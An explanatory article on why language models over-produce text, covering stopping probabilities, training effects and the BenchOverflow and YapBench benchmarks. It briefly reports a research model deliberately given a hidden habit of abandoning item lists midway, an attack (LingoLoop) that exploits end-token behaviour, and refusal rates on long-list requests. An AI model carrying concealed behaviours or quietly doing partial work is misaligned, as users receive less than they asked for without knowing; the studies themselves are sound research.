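# Why language models write too much: helpfulness training, list completion and decoding defaults

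## How a language model decides when to stop writing

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write more than a request needs. They add background nobody asked for, put a paragraph under every entry of a list, and sometimes keep writing until the software around them cuts them off. The extra text takes time to read, and it costs money because providers usually charge by the amount of text a model produces.

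*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from late 2025, "Who discovered penicillin?" with no other instructions. Two words, "Alexander Fleming", would have been enough. The model named Fleming within its first twenty words, then wrote more than 300 others about the contaminated dish, the Oxford team that turned the mould's product into a drug, wartime mass production and the 1945 Nobel Prize, and finished with a summary.

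Why the answer did not end at Fleming's name is a question about how these systems end an answer at all.

### The end token

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the model takes the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a 400-token answer takes 400 runs.

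No separate step fixes the length. Instead, one entry in the vocabulary is a special end token, and the response is complete when that token turns up, as *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of the process, explains. So in every round the model gives some probability to ending the answer right there. That number is the stopping probability. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) writes the length of an answer accordingly, as the first round in which the end token comes up:

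L = min{t ≥ 1 : token t is the end token}

In the simplest case, the probability of stopping has the same value, h, at every token. The chance that the answer ends at exactly the nth token is then (1 − h)^(n−1) × h, and the mean length is 1/h tokens. Lowering h from 0.5% to 0.25%, a change too small to notice at any single token, doubles the average length from 200 tokens to 400.

If a model has the same probability h of stopping after each token, the chance that an answer runs past 1,000 tokens is (1 − h)^1000. Halving h from 0.5% to 0.25% doubles the mean length, but it raises the chance of passing 1,000 tokens roughly twelvefold, from about 0.7% to about 8%.

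### Where answers can end

No real model has a constant h. Answers rarely break off in the middle of a phrase, so the stopping probability has to be close to zero through most of a sentence and jump at the end. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) found that, in several models that take images as well as text, the end token was much more probable after punctuation than after adjectives or adverbs. The same pattern occurs over longer stretches in structured text. In JSON, a data format that wraps its contents in braces, the stopping probability stays very low until the closing brace.

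The natural place to end a list is between items. If, for example, each item takes 40 tokens and the model has a 10% chance of stopping after each item and no chance of stopping elsewhere, the list averages ten items, or 400 tokens. A constant 0.25% chance of stopping at every token would give the same average length. Lowering the 10% to 5% doubles the average to twenty items, or 800 tokens. Training can therefore change the length of an answer a great deal by changing the stopping probability at only a few positions.

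*Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) tested models on describing images under set requirements, including a minimum number of words and a given number of sentences. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, tended to write past sentence ends where its text already met the length requirements. The researchers cut each of its saved outputs at the first such sentence end. Without retraining, this raised the share of outputs that met the vocabulary, syntax and length requirements together by 23.1 to 30.3 percentage points. But in a check on 30 images, the trimmed descriptions left out more of the important facts (recall fell by 4.8 points), while the accuracy of what remained rose slightly.

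If h is constant, the lengths of a model's answers to the same prompt should very nearly follow an exponential distribution. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* tested this on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with 100 answers to each. The exponential passed a standard goodness-of-fit test for only 10.7% of the prompts, while the log-t distribution, which has a heavier tail, passed for 93.1%. The log-t has an advantage because it has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has one, but a two-parameter version of the log-t still passed for 90.6%. The gamma distribution, which also has two parameters, passed for 32.0%.

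Answer lengths differ from what a constant h would produce mostly among the long answers. If h, the chance of stopping at each token, were constant, the 90th-percentile answer to a prompt would be about 3.3 times as long as the median answer, and the 99th-percentile answer about 6.6 times as long. The measured ratios were 4.6 and 10.8 on average. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, likewise found that answers to a single prompt have a heavy-tailed spread of lengths, and that no one length is the true one.

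One explanation is that early random choices send answers to the same prompt down different paths, some of which offer few chances to stop. If an answer on a given path has probability p of stopping at each token, the chance that it is still going after n tokens is about (1 − p)^n. If the density of p across paths behaves like c × p^(α−1) near zero, where c and α are positive constants, then averaging over many paths gives approximately c × Γ(α) / n^α, where Γ is the gamma function and Γ(α) is a constant. This falls far more slowly than any exponential. The measured lengths are consistent with the assumed spread of stopping rates but do not prove it.

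When a model stops depends only partly on chance, because the network carries information about how much text is still to come. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, simple formulas that calculate a number from a model's internal activations, to estimate length. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a probe on the model Llama-3.1-8B estimated the total length of an answer before the model generated the first token. Its estimates were off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for always guessing the median length.

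That improvement is modest, but there was little more to gain, because when the researchers sampled ten answers to the same problem, each differed in length from the median of the other nine by about 35 tokens on average. When they shifted the activations along the probe's direction, answers grew longer or shorter depending on the sign of the shift. This steering result covers one model and one dataset, and all the measurements exclude answers that never ended on their own.

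### What sets the stopping probability

During pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, in which an end token marks where each document finishes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a further round of pretraining at the Chinese company Baidu in which the training code ignored errors on the end token. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, and its score on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, fell by almost half, to 25.14. When the code counted those errors again, with the data unchanged, the score rose to 66.44.

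The model then goes through instruction tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers to requests. Each example shows where an answer ends. In the training format that *Gemma* (2024) describes for Google's open models, an end-of-turn token directly follows the reply "Who's there?" to a knock-knock joke. Longer examples teach the model to stop later. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) reviews work on image-description models trained on long captions. These models kept writing after they had covered everything relevant, partly because the end token had become less probable.

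Preference training then moves the model towards answers that people or AI judges prefer. Its best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). If the judges tend to prefer longer answers, this training can lower the stopping probability. Developers may add reinforcement learning that rewards other things, such as reaching a correct final answer or meeting a checklist of criteria. This can also lower the stopping probability if longer answers receive more reward.

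The training stages are less separate than this outline suggests. In *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared versions of one model, K2-Horizon-7B, saved at different points in its training. After pretraining, the model mostly favoured an end-of-document token, while the finished model favoured an end-of-turn token. Most of that change happened during "midtraining", a phase between pretraining and instruction tuning.

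Two settings affect when an answer ends after the model has been trained. The sampling rule is the method the software uses to pick a token from the model's probabilities, and it can make the end token more or less likely to be picked without changing the model. The output cap is the maximum number of tokens the system allows in one answer, and the text breaks off when it reaches that limit.

### Three kinds of length

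People use "verbosity" for at least three different things, and the causes above do not apply equally to all of them.

Sometimes a model writes a long output because the user asked for one. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026), a benchmark of prompts that draw very long outputs, gives the example of a request for 1,250 unique riddles. A model that replies with thousands of tokens is following the request. The reply may be expensive for whoever runs the model, but it isn't verbose in the sense of containing more text than a correct and sufficient answer needs.

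The penicillin answer is verbose in that sense, because almost all of it is detail the user did not ask for. To measure such detail, Borisov and colleagues wrote a minimal sufficient answer for each prompt, the shortest response that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. They then counted the characters a model wrote beyond it. The method depends on people agreeing about what is enough, so they revised or removed prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing. It works well for questions with one short answer but would be much harder to apply to a request for advice.

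Runaway generation occurs when a model keeps writing an answer until an outside limit stops it. The experiments by Yang and colleagues include a clear example whose cause is unrelated to helpfulness. They used on-policy distillation, in which a small "student" model writes answers and a larger "teacher" model scores every token. The score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the student's.

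The student, a Qwen3 model fresh from pretraining, ended its answers with the end-of-document token. The teacher, a finished chat model from the same family, used the end-of-turn token. The student therefore tended to receive a negative score whenever it stopped, because its end token differed from the teacher's. The student's probability for its own end token, measured where its answers finished, fell from about 0.8 to near zero. Many answers ran to the limit of 7,168 tokens, often with the correct solution near the beginning and repetition after it.

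Having the software accept the teacher's end token as well made almost no difference, because the student gave that token a probability of around one in a hundred billion. Changing the training score so that both tokens counted as a single "stop" action restored stopping and brought lengths much closer to the teacher's in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and, less fully, Llama 3.2. This is strong evidence of a cause, since the researchers changed one thing and the effect largely went away. However, in a long run with K2-Horizon, the stopping probability collapsed again late in training even with the correction, and the researchers have no explanation for that.

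These kinds can't be told apart by token count alone, because the riddle request and the broken student can both produce an answer that ends at the cap. Feiglin and colleagues define "overflow" by the absolute number of tokens, and their prompts include demands for 1,200 trivia questions and for a poem that never ends, so much of the overflow they count is length the prompt requested.

### The BenchOverflow explanation

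Feiglin and colleagues attribute overflow to "ordinary helpfulness priors and decoding defaults". The priors are tendencies left by training, which they say has taught models that people like broad and detailed answers, that a list should be finished, and that spelling out every step makes an answer look thorough. Decoding defaults are the sampling settings and length caps a system uses when nobody changes them.

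If models have learned that users value detail, the probability of stopping should stay low even when the answer is already sufficient. If they have learned to complete lists, it should stay low between items until the list looks finished. If they habitually expand answers step by step, it should also stay low between steps. If decoding defaults matter, changing only the decoding settings should make the same model's answers longer or shorter.

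The paper cites two others in support of the three tendencies, but neither tests them. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes worked examples with their intermediate steps, and models then solve more reasoning problems correctly. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning for one problem and keeps the most common final answer. Both papers are about getting more answers right, which gives a reason why step-by-step text can be useful, but they do not examine what users value or whether training has taught models to finish lists.

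The benchmark's own experiments don't settle the question either. Feiglin and colleagues ran nine finished models, which shows how long the outputs are but not which stage of training made them that long. They suggest that differences between the models "likely" come from differences in preference training, with some developers favouring brevity and others tolerating length, but they infer this from the outputs and did not vary the training itself. For decoding, they ran the open models at a single temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of token is) and left the commercial ones on their providers' defaults. They include a systematic comparison of temperatures in their future work.

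## What models do when asked for lists, and for single facts

Feiglin and colleagues did not vary any model's training, but the outputs they collected can test part of their explanation. If training has taught models to finish lists, a request for a long list should produce a long attempt at one. YapBench, the source of Borisov and colleagues' penicillin answer, covers the opposite case, where a few words are enough.

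### Nine kinds of long request

BenchOverflow has more than 300 prompts for each of nine kinds of request. GPT-4o wrote the prompts from the researchers' description of each kind and their good and bad examples. Three kinds concern lists. One specifies a very large number of items or words, one asks for "all" members of a vast category, and one asks for a fairly short list with several pieces of text under every entry. The other six ask a model to copy out a long public-domain text, convert a text into another format, play out a scene between characters, show every step of a procedure, write without stopping, or produce text that takes unusually many tokens for its length.

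For each kind, the researchers drew 100 prompts and ran them four times on each of nine models, for 3,600 answers per model. Six were small open models, two each from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families. The other three were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and an unspecified version of Claude Sonnet. For comparison, each model wrote 400 answers to ordinary prompts from OASST2, a community-built collection of conversations with assistants. Every prompt came with the system message "You are a helpful assistant", and the researchers capped answers at 5,000 tokens.

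The main measure is the cap-saturation rate (CSR), the share of answers longer than some threshold τ:

CSR@τ = (answers longer than τ tokens) / (all answers)

Feiglin and colleagues report the share of answers that reached 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens. Answers were capped at 5,000 tokens, so it is unknown how long the answers that reached the cap would have become without it.

Answers reached the cap most often when the request was for a very large stated number of items or for token-heavy text. An automatically generated online summary of Feiglin and colleagues' results gives some percentages from their heatmaps. When asked for a stated number of items, Claude Sonnet reached the cap in 69% of its answers, GPT-5 in 63% and Llama-3.2-3B in 39.8%. When asked for token-heavy text, GPT-5 passed 3,000 tokens in 75.5% of its answers, Qwen3-8B in 51.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 38.8%. These numbers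 are second-hand, though each corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 400.

Requests for copying, endless writing or short lists with expanded entries produced answers that varied widely in length, many of them very long. Requests for "all" items, format conversions or role play mostly produced medium to long answers, which reached the length cap less consistently.

Feiglin and colleagues write that answers to the ordinary prompts rarely passed any of the three thresholds. That can't be true of GPT-5, whose answers to those prompts averaged 1,933 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,066. By Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, at least 43% of those answers must have been longer than 1,000 tokens. The other models' averages ranged from 310 tokens for Claude Sonnet to 1,301 for Qwen3-8B.

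Repeating a prompt usually produced answers of similar length. For GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, both Gemmas and the smaller Qwen, the standard deviation across the four runs of a prompt was mostly close to zero. For the two Llamas, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B, it sometimes exceeded 1,000 tokens. Part of the apparent stability comes from the cap, because when all four answers are cut off at 5,000 tokens, the standard deviation is zero even if their full lengths would have differed.

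The length of an answer depends on the model as well as the request. The nine models did not all write their longest answers to the same prompts. The two Llamas came fairly close to doing so, with a correlation of about 0.7 between their answer lengths, but the correlation was around 0.4 or lower for the two Qwens and 0.23 for the two Gemmas, which belong to different generations. On requests for a stated number of items, the correlation between Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B was negative.

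### How a list multiplies length

One of the benchmark's prompts asks for 20 notable literary works with three detailed interpretations of each, or 60 interpretations in all. If each takes 80 tokens, about 60 words, they come to 4,800 tokens. A ten-token line naming each work brings the answer to exactly 5,000, the cap. In general, the length of such a list is

L = N × (t + k × m)

where N is the number of entries, t the number of tokens that name an entry, k the number of pieces of text under each entry, and m the length of one piece in tokens.

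The user fixed N at 20 and k at 3, but left m to the model. With 25 tokens per interpretation, the answer takes 1,700 tokens, and with 120 it would take 7,400. A model that tends to add a 20-token sentence to each explanation would lengthen a single explanation by 20 tokens and this list by 1,200.

The end token has little effect on m, the length of each entry. An entry ends when the model writes a line break and the next number or title. Training could therefore lengthen every entry without changing how likely the model is to stop after the last one.

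BenchOverflow records only the total length of an answer, so it cannot show how much of that length comes from the user requesting 60 interpretations and how much from the model's habit of making each one long.

### Refusals and unfinished lists

Feiglin and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, label each answer as a refusal or not. The table gives the lowest, median and highest percentages of refusals among the models tested.

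| Request | Fewest | Median | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All" items of a vast category | 45.0 | 76.8 | 92.8 |
| Copying out a long text | 5.0 | 33.1 | 80.5 |
| Converting a text into another format | 6.0 | 31.0 | 69.5 |
| A very large stated number of items or words | 10.0 | 28.0 | 82.0 |
| Token-heavy text | 6.8 | 18.0 | 61.0 |
| Writing without end | 1.0 | 6.8 | 10.0 |
| Ordinary prompts (OASST2) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
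| Every step of a procedure | 0.0 | 2.3 | 9.8 |
| A short list with expanded entries | 0.0 | 1.0 | 24.3 |
| Role play | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Requests to list "all" of something drew the most refusals from all nine models, which would not be expected if models had simply learned to complete enumerations. The reason is probably that many of these lists are impossible. One of the benchmark's examples asks for every integer that fits in 32 bits, about 4.3 billion numbers, and it is sensible to offer a formula or a sample instead.

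Most models rarely refuse when the list is short and the task is mainly to expand its entries. Seven of the nine models refused at most 5.3% of these requests, while Qwen3-4B refused 22% and Gemma-2-9B 24%. The results fit the claim that models tend to carry out requests for lists they can finish, which is narrower than the claim Feiglin and colleagues make.

The judge's instructions defined a refusal as an answer in which the model "declines, avoids, or only partially fulfills the request", so the percentages include both flat refusals and partial lists. The judge's prompt, as printed, also has a place for the answer but none for the request. Without the request, a judge can't identify a list of 200 questions as incomplete when the user wanted 1,200, unless the shortfall is stated in the answer.

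No answer can fulfil a request for endless writing, yet the judge labelled at most 10% of any model's answers as refusals, presumably because a poem that ends looks complete. The researchers had people check 100 of the labels and found high agreement, but do not say whether these people saw the requests.

Combining the refusal rates with the second-hand cap figures gives a more direct test. The published examples of requests for a stated number of items are for 1,000 or more, far too many to fit in 5,000 tokens, so a model that kept listing items until it finished would hit the cap every time. Llama-3.2-3B hit it in 39.8% of its answers, and the judge labelled 12% as refusals. At least 48% of its answers therefore stopped before both the cap and the requested number, but were not labelled as refusals. The same subtraction gives at least 27% for GPT-5. For Claude Sonnet the minimum is only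 3%, so its behaviour could be much closer to what the list-completion claim predicts.

An answer labelled as a refusal can still be very long. On requests for a stated number of items and for token-heavy text, GPT-5, both Llamas, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B all produced "refusals" close to the cap. Feiglin and colleagues describe answers in which the model apologises that the task would take too long, promises a short version, and then continues for several thousand tokens. Some of these refusals are long because the judge's definition includes partial answers, such as 300 questions out of a requested 2,000 with a note at the end. Refusals to list "all" of something were usually real refusals, and often stayed under 1,000 tokens.

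### Questions that need only a short answer

Borisov and colleagues built YapBench from 304 English prompts for which a short answer is enough. Of these, 126 are factual questions, 118 ask for one line of code or one command, and 60 are unclear inputs, such as a lone number or "fix this", where the best reply is a brief clarifying question. An answer's score is the number of characters by which it exceeds the minimal answer, or zero if it is no longer than that. For example, a model asked for the freezing point of water in Celsius can answer "0", and a reply that adds the Fahrenheit value and a note about impurities scores 146. The researchers average a model's median scores from the three groups so that a few very long answers don't dominate the result.

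The researchers tested 76 models, counting some twice because they ran with reasoning both on and off. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the fewest excess characters, averaging 22.7, and GLM-4.5, a Chinese model from 2025, had the most, averaging 1,427. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct because, they said, nearly any current model can answer such questions.

The amount of extra text each model wrote varied a good deal between the groups. GPT-5 added a median of 8.5 characters to its answers to factual questions, the lowest of any model, but 272.5 to its replies to unclear inputs. Llama-3.1-8B added 96.5 characters to factual answers and 715.5 to answers that called for a one-line command. Explanations and formatting account for much of the excess on commands. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the command that displays the status of a Git repository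 (a store of code and its history), it gave the command, explained it, showed sample output and listed several variants.

When an input doesn't make clear what the user wants, some models offer a lot of information. Sent only "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, molybdenum, rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson. DeepSeek-V3.2, sent only "1", produced reasoning that included the words "Since the instruction is to be helpful" before it decided to offer facts about the number. The researchers had sent no system prompt, so they had given no such instruction. This fits the idea of a helpfulness prior unusually well, but it is a single example, and a model's written reasoning need not reflect what produced its answer.

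*Compression Method Matters* (2026) reports something similar in DeepSeek's chat model, using prompts that software had compressed, damaging some of the instructions. When little of the instruction survived, most answers reached the 1,024-token limit. But the badly damaged prompts and the better-preserved ones came from different sets of programming problems, so other differences between the sets may explain part of the effect.

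### GPT-5's conflicting results

Three models appear under the same name in both benchmarks, and their order reverses completely.

| Model | Mean length on ordinary prompts, BenchOverflow (tokens) | Median excess on factual questions, YapBench (characters) | Overall excess, YapBench (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933 | 8.5 | 100.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 | 42 | 210.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 465 | 96.5 | 315.7 |

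Hidden reasoning could explain much of this. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers often hide that text from the user. Borisov and colleagues count only the visible answer when the provider reports the reasoning separately, which can leave out most of what a model writes. In one of their examples, the open model Olmo-3.1-32B-Think received only the prompt "1" and wrote more than 400 words of reasoning before an eight-word reply. For commercial models, Feiglin and colleagues used the token counts that providers reported, but do not say whether those counts include reasoning.

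When they added a reminder to be brief, GPT-5's average on ordinary prompts fell only to 1,365 tokens, while the averages of the other eight models fell to between 51 and 152. That would make sense if most of GPT-5's tokens were hidden reasoning, which a request for a brief answer need not shorten. OpenAI lists reasoning and verbosity as separate settings for controlling the length of GPT-5's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash can also reason, but an average of 51 tokens leaves little room for it. Either Gemini did hardly any reasoning in these runs or its count left the reasoning out. If the count left it out, the figures for the two models measure different things.

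The prompts differ as well. OASST2 contains open questions that need longer answers than a request for the name of a capital city, and GPT-5 may be brief on facts and long on everything else. Separate counts of visible and hidden tokens for the same answers would show how much of the output users see, but Feiglin and colleagues do not give them. The figure of 1,933 tokens is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 writes long visible answers.

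Reasoning does not reliably lengthen the visible answer. In YapBench, turning reasoning on halved DeepSeek-V3.2's overall excess, from 426 to 215 characters, but tripled Qwen-Plus's, from 267 to 800. It made almost no difference for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Runaway generation can still make a model reach its output cap on ordinary tasks. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, on standard mathematics and programming problems, and 197 of 2,382 responses (8.3%) reached a cap of 8K tokens. Raising the cap to 32K cut the share on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 19% to 2.6%, so most of those responses had only needed more tokens. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the share fell only from 12.2% to 10.4%. Responses that are still going at 32K tokens look more like runaway generation.

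### Newer models

Borisov and colleagues found that newer models were slightly more verbose, with a correlation of 0.21 across the 57 models whose release dates they had. Release date would then account for only about 4% of the variation in verbosity between models. If there were no trend, 57 unrelated models would still show a correlation at least this strong about 12% of the time.

The *output length* data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, show a much sharper rise between two successive models. On the same mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 used 593 tokens per question and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 used 1,436. The score also rose, from 0.08 to 0.22, so at least some of the extra text was probably useful working.

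YapBench's published results stop at models from about the end of 2025. Measurements of later models show how long the answers are but not how much of the text was unnecessary, because they do not compare answers with a minimal one. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), models developed ideas under set constraints, in some runs over several turns. Of 304 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 221 contained at least one message that hit the 4,096-token cap, compared with 48 of 303 runs with Gemini Pro. Runs with several messages had more chances to hit the cap, but 125 of the Sonnet runs hit it in the final message.

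*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, asked models for briefs of no more than 3,000 words. GPT-6 Astra averaged 2,333 words. When the researchers removed the limit, it wrote about three times as much, and its score on a checklist of what a good brief should contain rose from 0.485 to 0.562, so some of the extra text was useful. With the limit in place, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 5,200 words before the software cut its briefs down. It scored 0.371, while Qwen3.8-Max, which never reached the limit, scored 0.410.

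## What instruction tuning teaches about length and lists

Some of the habits that BenchOverflow and YapBench recorded could start in pretraining, before the model sees any example answers. Books and web pages contain many numbered lists, and in nearly all of them item 4 follows item 3.

### Lists in pretrained models

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that do this counting. An attention head is a small component of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to the point where the model is predicting the next one. Given a token from an ordered sequence, such as "Monday", "first" or "3", some heads raise the probability of the token that follows it in that sequence. The researchers tested heads on eight kinds of sequence and called a head a successor head if it favoured the correct successor over every other member of the sequence for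 more than half the tokens.

Successor heads are attention heads that map an item in a sequence to the next one, such as 2 to 3. "Successor Heads: Recurring, Interpretable Attention Heads In The Wild" found them in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2. GPT-2 and Pythia never went through instruction tuning, so their successor heads must come from pretraining. In ordinary text, these heads help models predict the next number in a numbered list.

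A successor head maps 8 to 9 just as it maps 7 to 8, so it can't determine where a numbered list ends. Something else has to end the list, such as a heading that specifies ten items or a topic with nothing left to cover.

There is less evidence that models copy the format of entries. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) includes a test of whether models copy words. Mary writes down "window, door, roof" and later reads her list again, and a good model should predict the same three words. The test does not show whether a model gives the eighth entry of a list the same format as the seventh, or how often it adds an entry to a list that is already complete.

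Pretrained models tend to treat a request as a pattern to continue. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", which a model should answer with a recipe rather than "Give me a recipe for cake". Instruction tuning is the usual remedy.

### The end token as a training target

In instruction tuning, the model reads a request x followed by an example answer y, and the training code measures how well it predicted each token of the answer. *LongAlign* (2024) writes the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

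loss = −Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only the answer's tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict the request. The end token that closes each example is the last y. In a 400-token answer, the right prediction is therefore the end token at one position and some other token at the other 399. At each of those 399, raising the probability of the right token takes probability away from the other tokens, including the end token.

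In the simplest case, the stopping probability h is the same at every token. If the training set has N answers with T tokens in total, the loss is lowest at h = N/T, or one divided by the average length of the examples. The model's answers would then have the same average length. When h varies by position, the same reasoning applies to each kind of position separately. For example, the best stopping probability after the first complete sentence of a factual answer is the share of such examples that end there. If the people or models who wrote the examples nearly always added background after naming Alexander Fleming, the trained model should too.

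How the training code averages the loss also matters. It can average over all tokens in a batch, or first within each answer and then across answers, which gives each token of a long answer less weight. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, found that averaging within each answer first made their model worse at long writing tasks, and they chose to average over all tokens instead.

In the simple model with a single h, and with equal numbers of 100-token and 900-token examples, averaging over tokens gives an average answer length of 500 tokens, while averaging within answers first gives 180. The gap should be smaller in a real model, which can learn to match the length of its answer to the request.

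Learning when to stop is a large part of instruction tuning, and Hewitt and colleagues reproduced some of the tuning's effects with three handwritten rules. Applied to the pretrained Llama-2-7B, the rules slowly raise the probability of the end token as the answer grows, penalise repeated tokens, and adjust the probabilities of 15 particular words. An AI judge, with a correction for length, preferred the resulting answers to those of an instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B in 24.4% of comparisons, up from 2.4% for the pretrained model without the rules.

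### What completed lists would teach

Suppose the training examples contain many requests for ten tips, and every answer gives all ten. The loss is lowest when the model's probability of stopping is zero after each of the first nine tips and 100% after the tenth. The model would not learn from these examples to stop after six good tips and explain that the rest would be padding. If one answer in five did stop after the sixth tip, the best stopping probability there would be 20%, and the average list would have 9.2 tips.

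When a request doesn't specify a number of items, the model learns one from its training examples. If half the example answers to questions like "How can I sleep better?" contain five tips and half contain ten, the model should stop after the fifth tip half the time and after the tenth otherwise, so a user who needed one tip gets at least five.

The examples provide more evidence about the length of each entry than about the length of the whole answer, because a ten-item list contains ten entry endings but only one answer ending. If every entry consists of a name and two sentences, the model is trained on that pattern ten times per list. When it later writes a list, it can also copy the pattern from the entries it has already written. Two sentences per entry could become the default even for a user who wanted only the names.

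The loss favours this if the model fits its examples perfectly and new requests resemble them. This reasoning does not settle what the model does with a request for 1,200 trivia questions, which few example sets are likely to contain. It also shows that the list-completion claim by Feiglin and colleagues depends on what developers put in their examples.

Researchers can also build a model with the opposite habit. One of the test models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) sometimes stops early when a user gives it 8 to 14 items to process one by one, handling the first few and leaving the rest. Because the researchers planted this habit deliberately, it is weak evidence of how often ordinary examples produce either behaviour. The experiments that vary ordinary examples measure the length of whole answers and don't count list items.

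### Selecting the longest examples

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on only the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. Alpaca is a set of 52,000 requests with answers by an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. For comparison, they trained the same model, with the same settings, on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo had rated best.

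On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 requests, the model trained on the longest examples wrote 1,810 characters on average and the other wrote 745. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B also wrote about twice as much after training on the longest examples as they did after training on the other set. The two sets differ in more than length, so this is an imperfect test of length alone, but the effect is large and appears in all three models.

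However, a model's answers do not lengthen in proportion to the examples it is trained on. LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that other researchers selected from online forums or wrote by hand, has answers more than twice as long as the longest in Alpaca, but Llama-2-7B trained on LIMA wrote only 1,360 characters on average. The 1,000 longest answers in another set, Evol-Instruct, are more than twice as long as LIMA's, but training on them made the model's answers only 28.9% longer than training on LIMA did. This may be because long examples often follow requests that clearly call for a long answer, so a model can learn when to write at length without writing more everywhere.

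More training on long examples also did not keep making answers longer. Zhao and colleagues tracked one model over repeated passes through a polished version of the long Alpaca examples. After an early phase, its answers got shorter, while an AI judge gave them increasingly high ratings.

Some of the extra length may have been runaway generation. When Zhao and colleagues raised the output cap from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, the average answer of the Llama-2-7B model trained on the longest Alpaca examples grew from 1,810 to 2,290 characters. A higher cap can lengthen only answers that had reached the old one, each by at most 2,048 tokens, or roughly 9,000 characters. So at least 5% or so of the answers must have reached the old cap, although the average answer was only about 400 tokens long.

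### The longest examples as a ceiling

In 2024, Bai and colleagues studied the opposite problem, models that stop too early. They asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, and none wrote much more than 2,000. When asked for more than 10,000 words, the models wrote shorter texts on average because they refused more often.

To find out why, they made three training sets from 180,000 example conversations by removing every answer longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. They trained the same pretrained model, GLM-4-9B, on each set and asked for texts of up to 4,000 words.

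| Longest example answer (words) | Share of examples kept | Longest output (words, approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 72% | 600 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 900 |
| 2,000 | 99.9% | 1,800 |

The second and third sets differ by less than 2% of the original examples, yet the longest output doubled. Evidently, a few long examples can determine how long a model's outputs can get. *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024) repeats this explanation and notes that answers of more than 2,000 words made up only about 0.1% of the chat examples.

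A ceiling of this kind might explain why so many of Llama-3.2-3B's lists in BenchOverflow stopped short of both the requested number of items and the token cap. Two thousand words is about 2,700 tokens, just over half of the 5,000-token cap. Newer models can write much more, as GPT-6 Astra did in MA-Bench once it had no word limit.

Bai and colleagues then added 6,000 long examples. GPT-4o wrote these by planning each text and then writing it one paragraph at a time, which made its output much longer than usual. After training on the enlarged set, two models could write 10,000 to 20,000 words. GLM-4-9B did not start padding short texts. For requests of under 500 words, its score for matching the requested length was 83.9 with the long examples and 83.8 without them. But every request in this test stated a word count, so the result shows that the model learned to follow stated lengths but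 doesn't show how much it writes when the user gives none.

Long examples did not always help. Bai and colleagues also tried 6,000 long texts from pretraining data, for which another model had generated matching requests. GLM-4-9B got no closer to the requested length after training on these than it had without any added long examples. They blame messy web text and artificial requests.

Quan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts*, had more success with a similar method. They found that existing sets of long examples worked poorly when the requests lacked suitable length requirements, so they added these to the requests. Training on human-written texts with the rewritten requests raised the length score of Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 3.4 to 58.3 out of 100. The same method raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only from 2.4 to 18.5, and the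 resulting model often repeated itself.

The Self-Lengthen method needs neither long texts written by humans nor a stronger model. One copy of a model, the Generator, writes an answer, and a second copy, the Extender, makes it longer. The Extender starts by expanding the first half of the answer to about the length of the whole. Then, given the full original answer and most of the expanded half, it continues from there to the end, producing a text about twice as long as the original.

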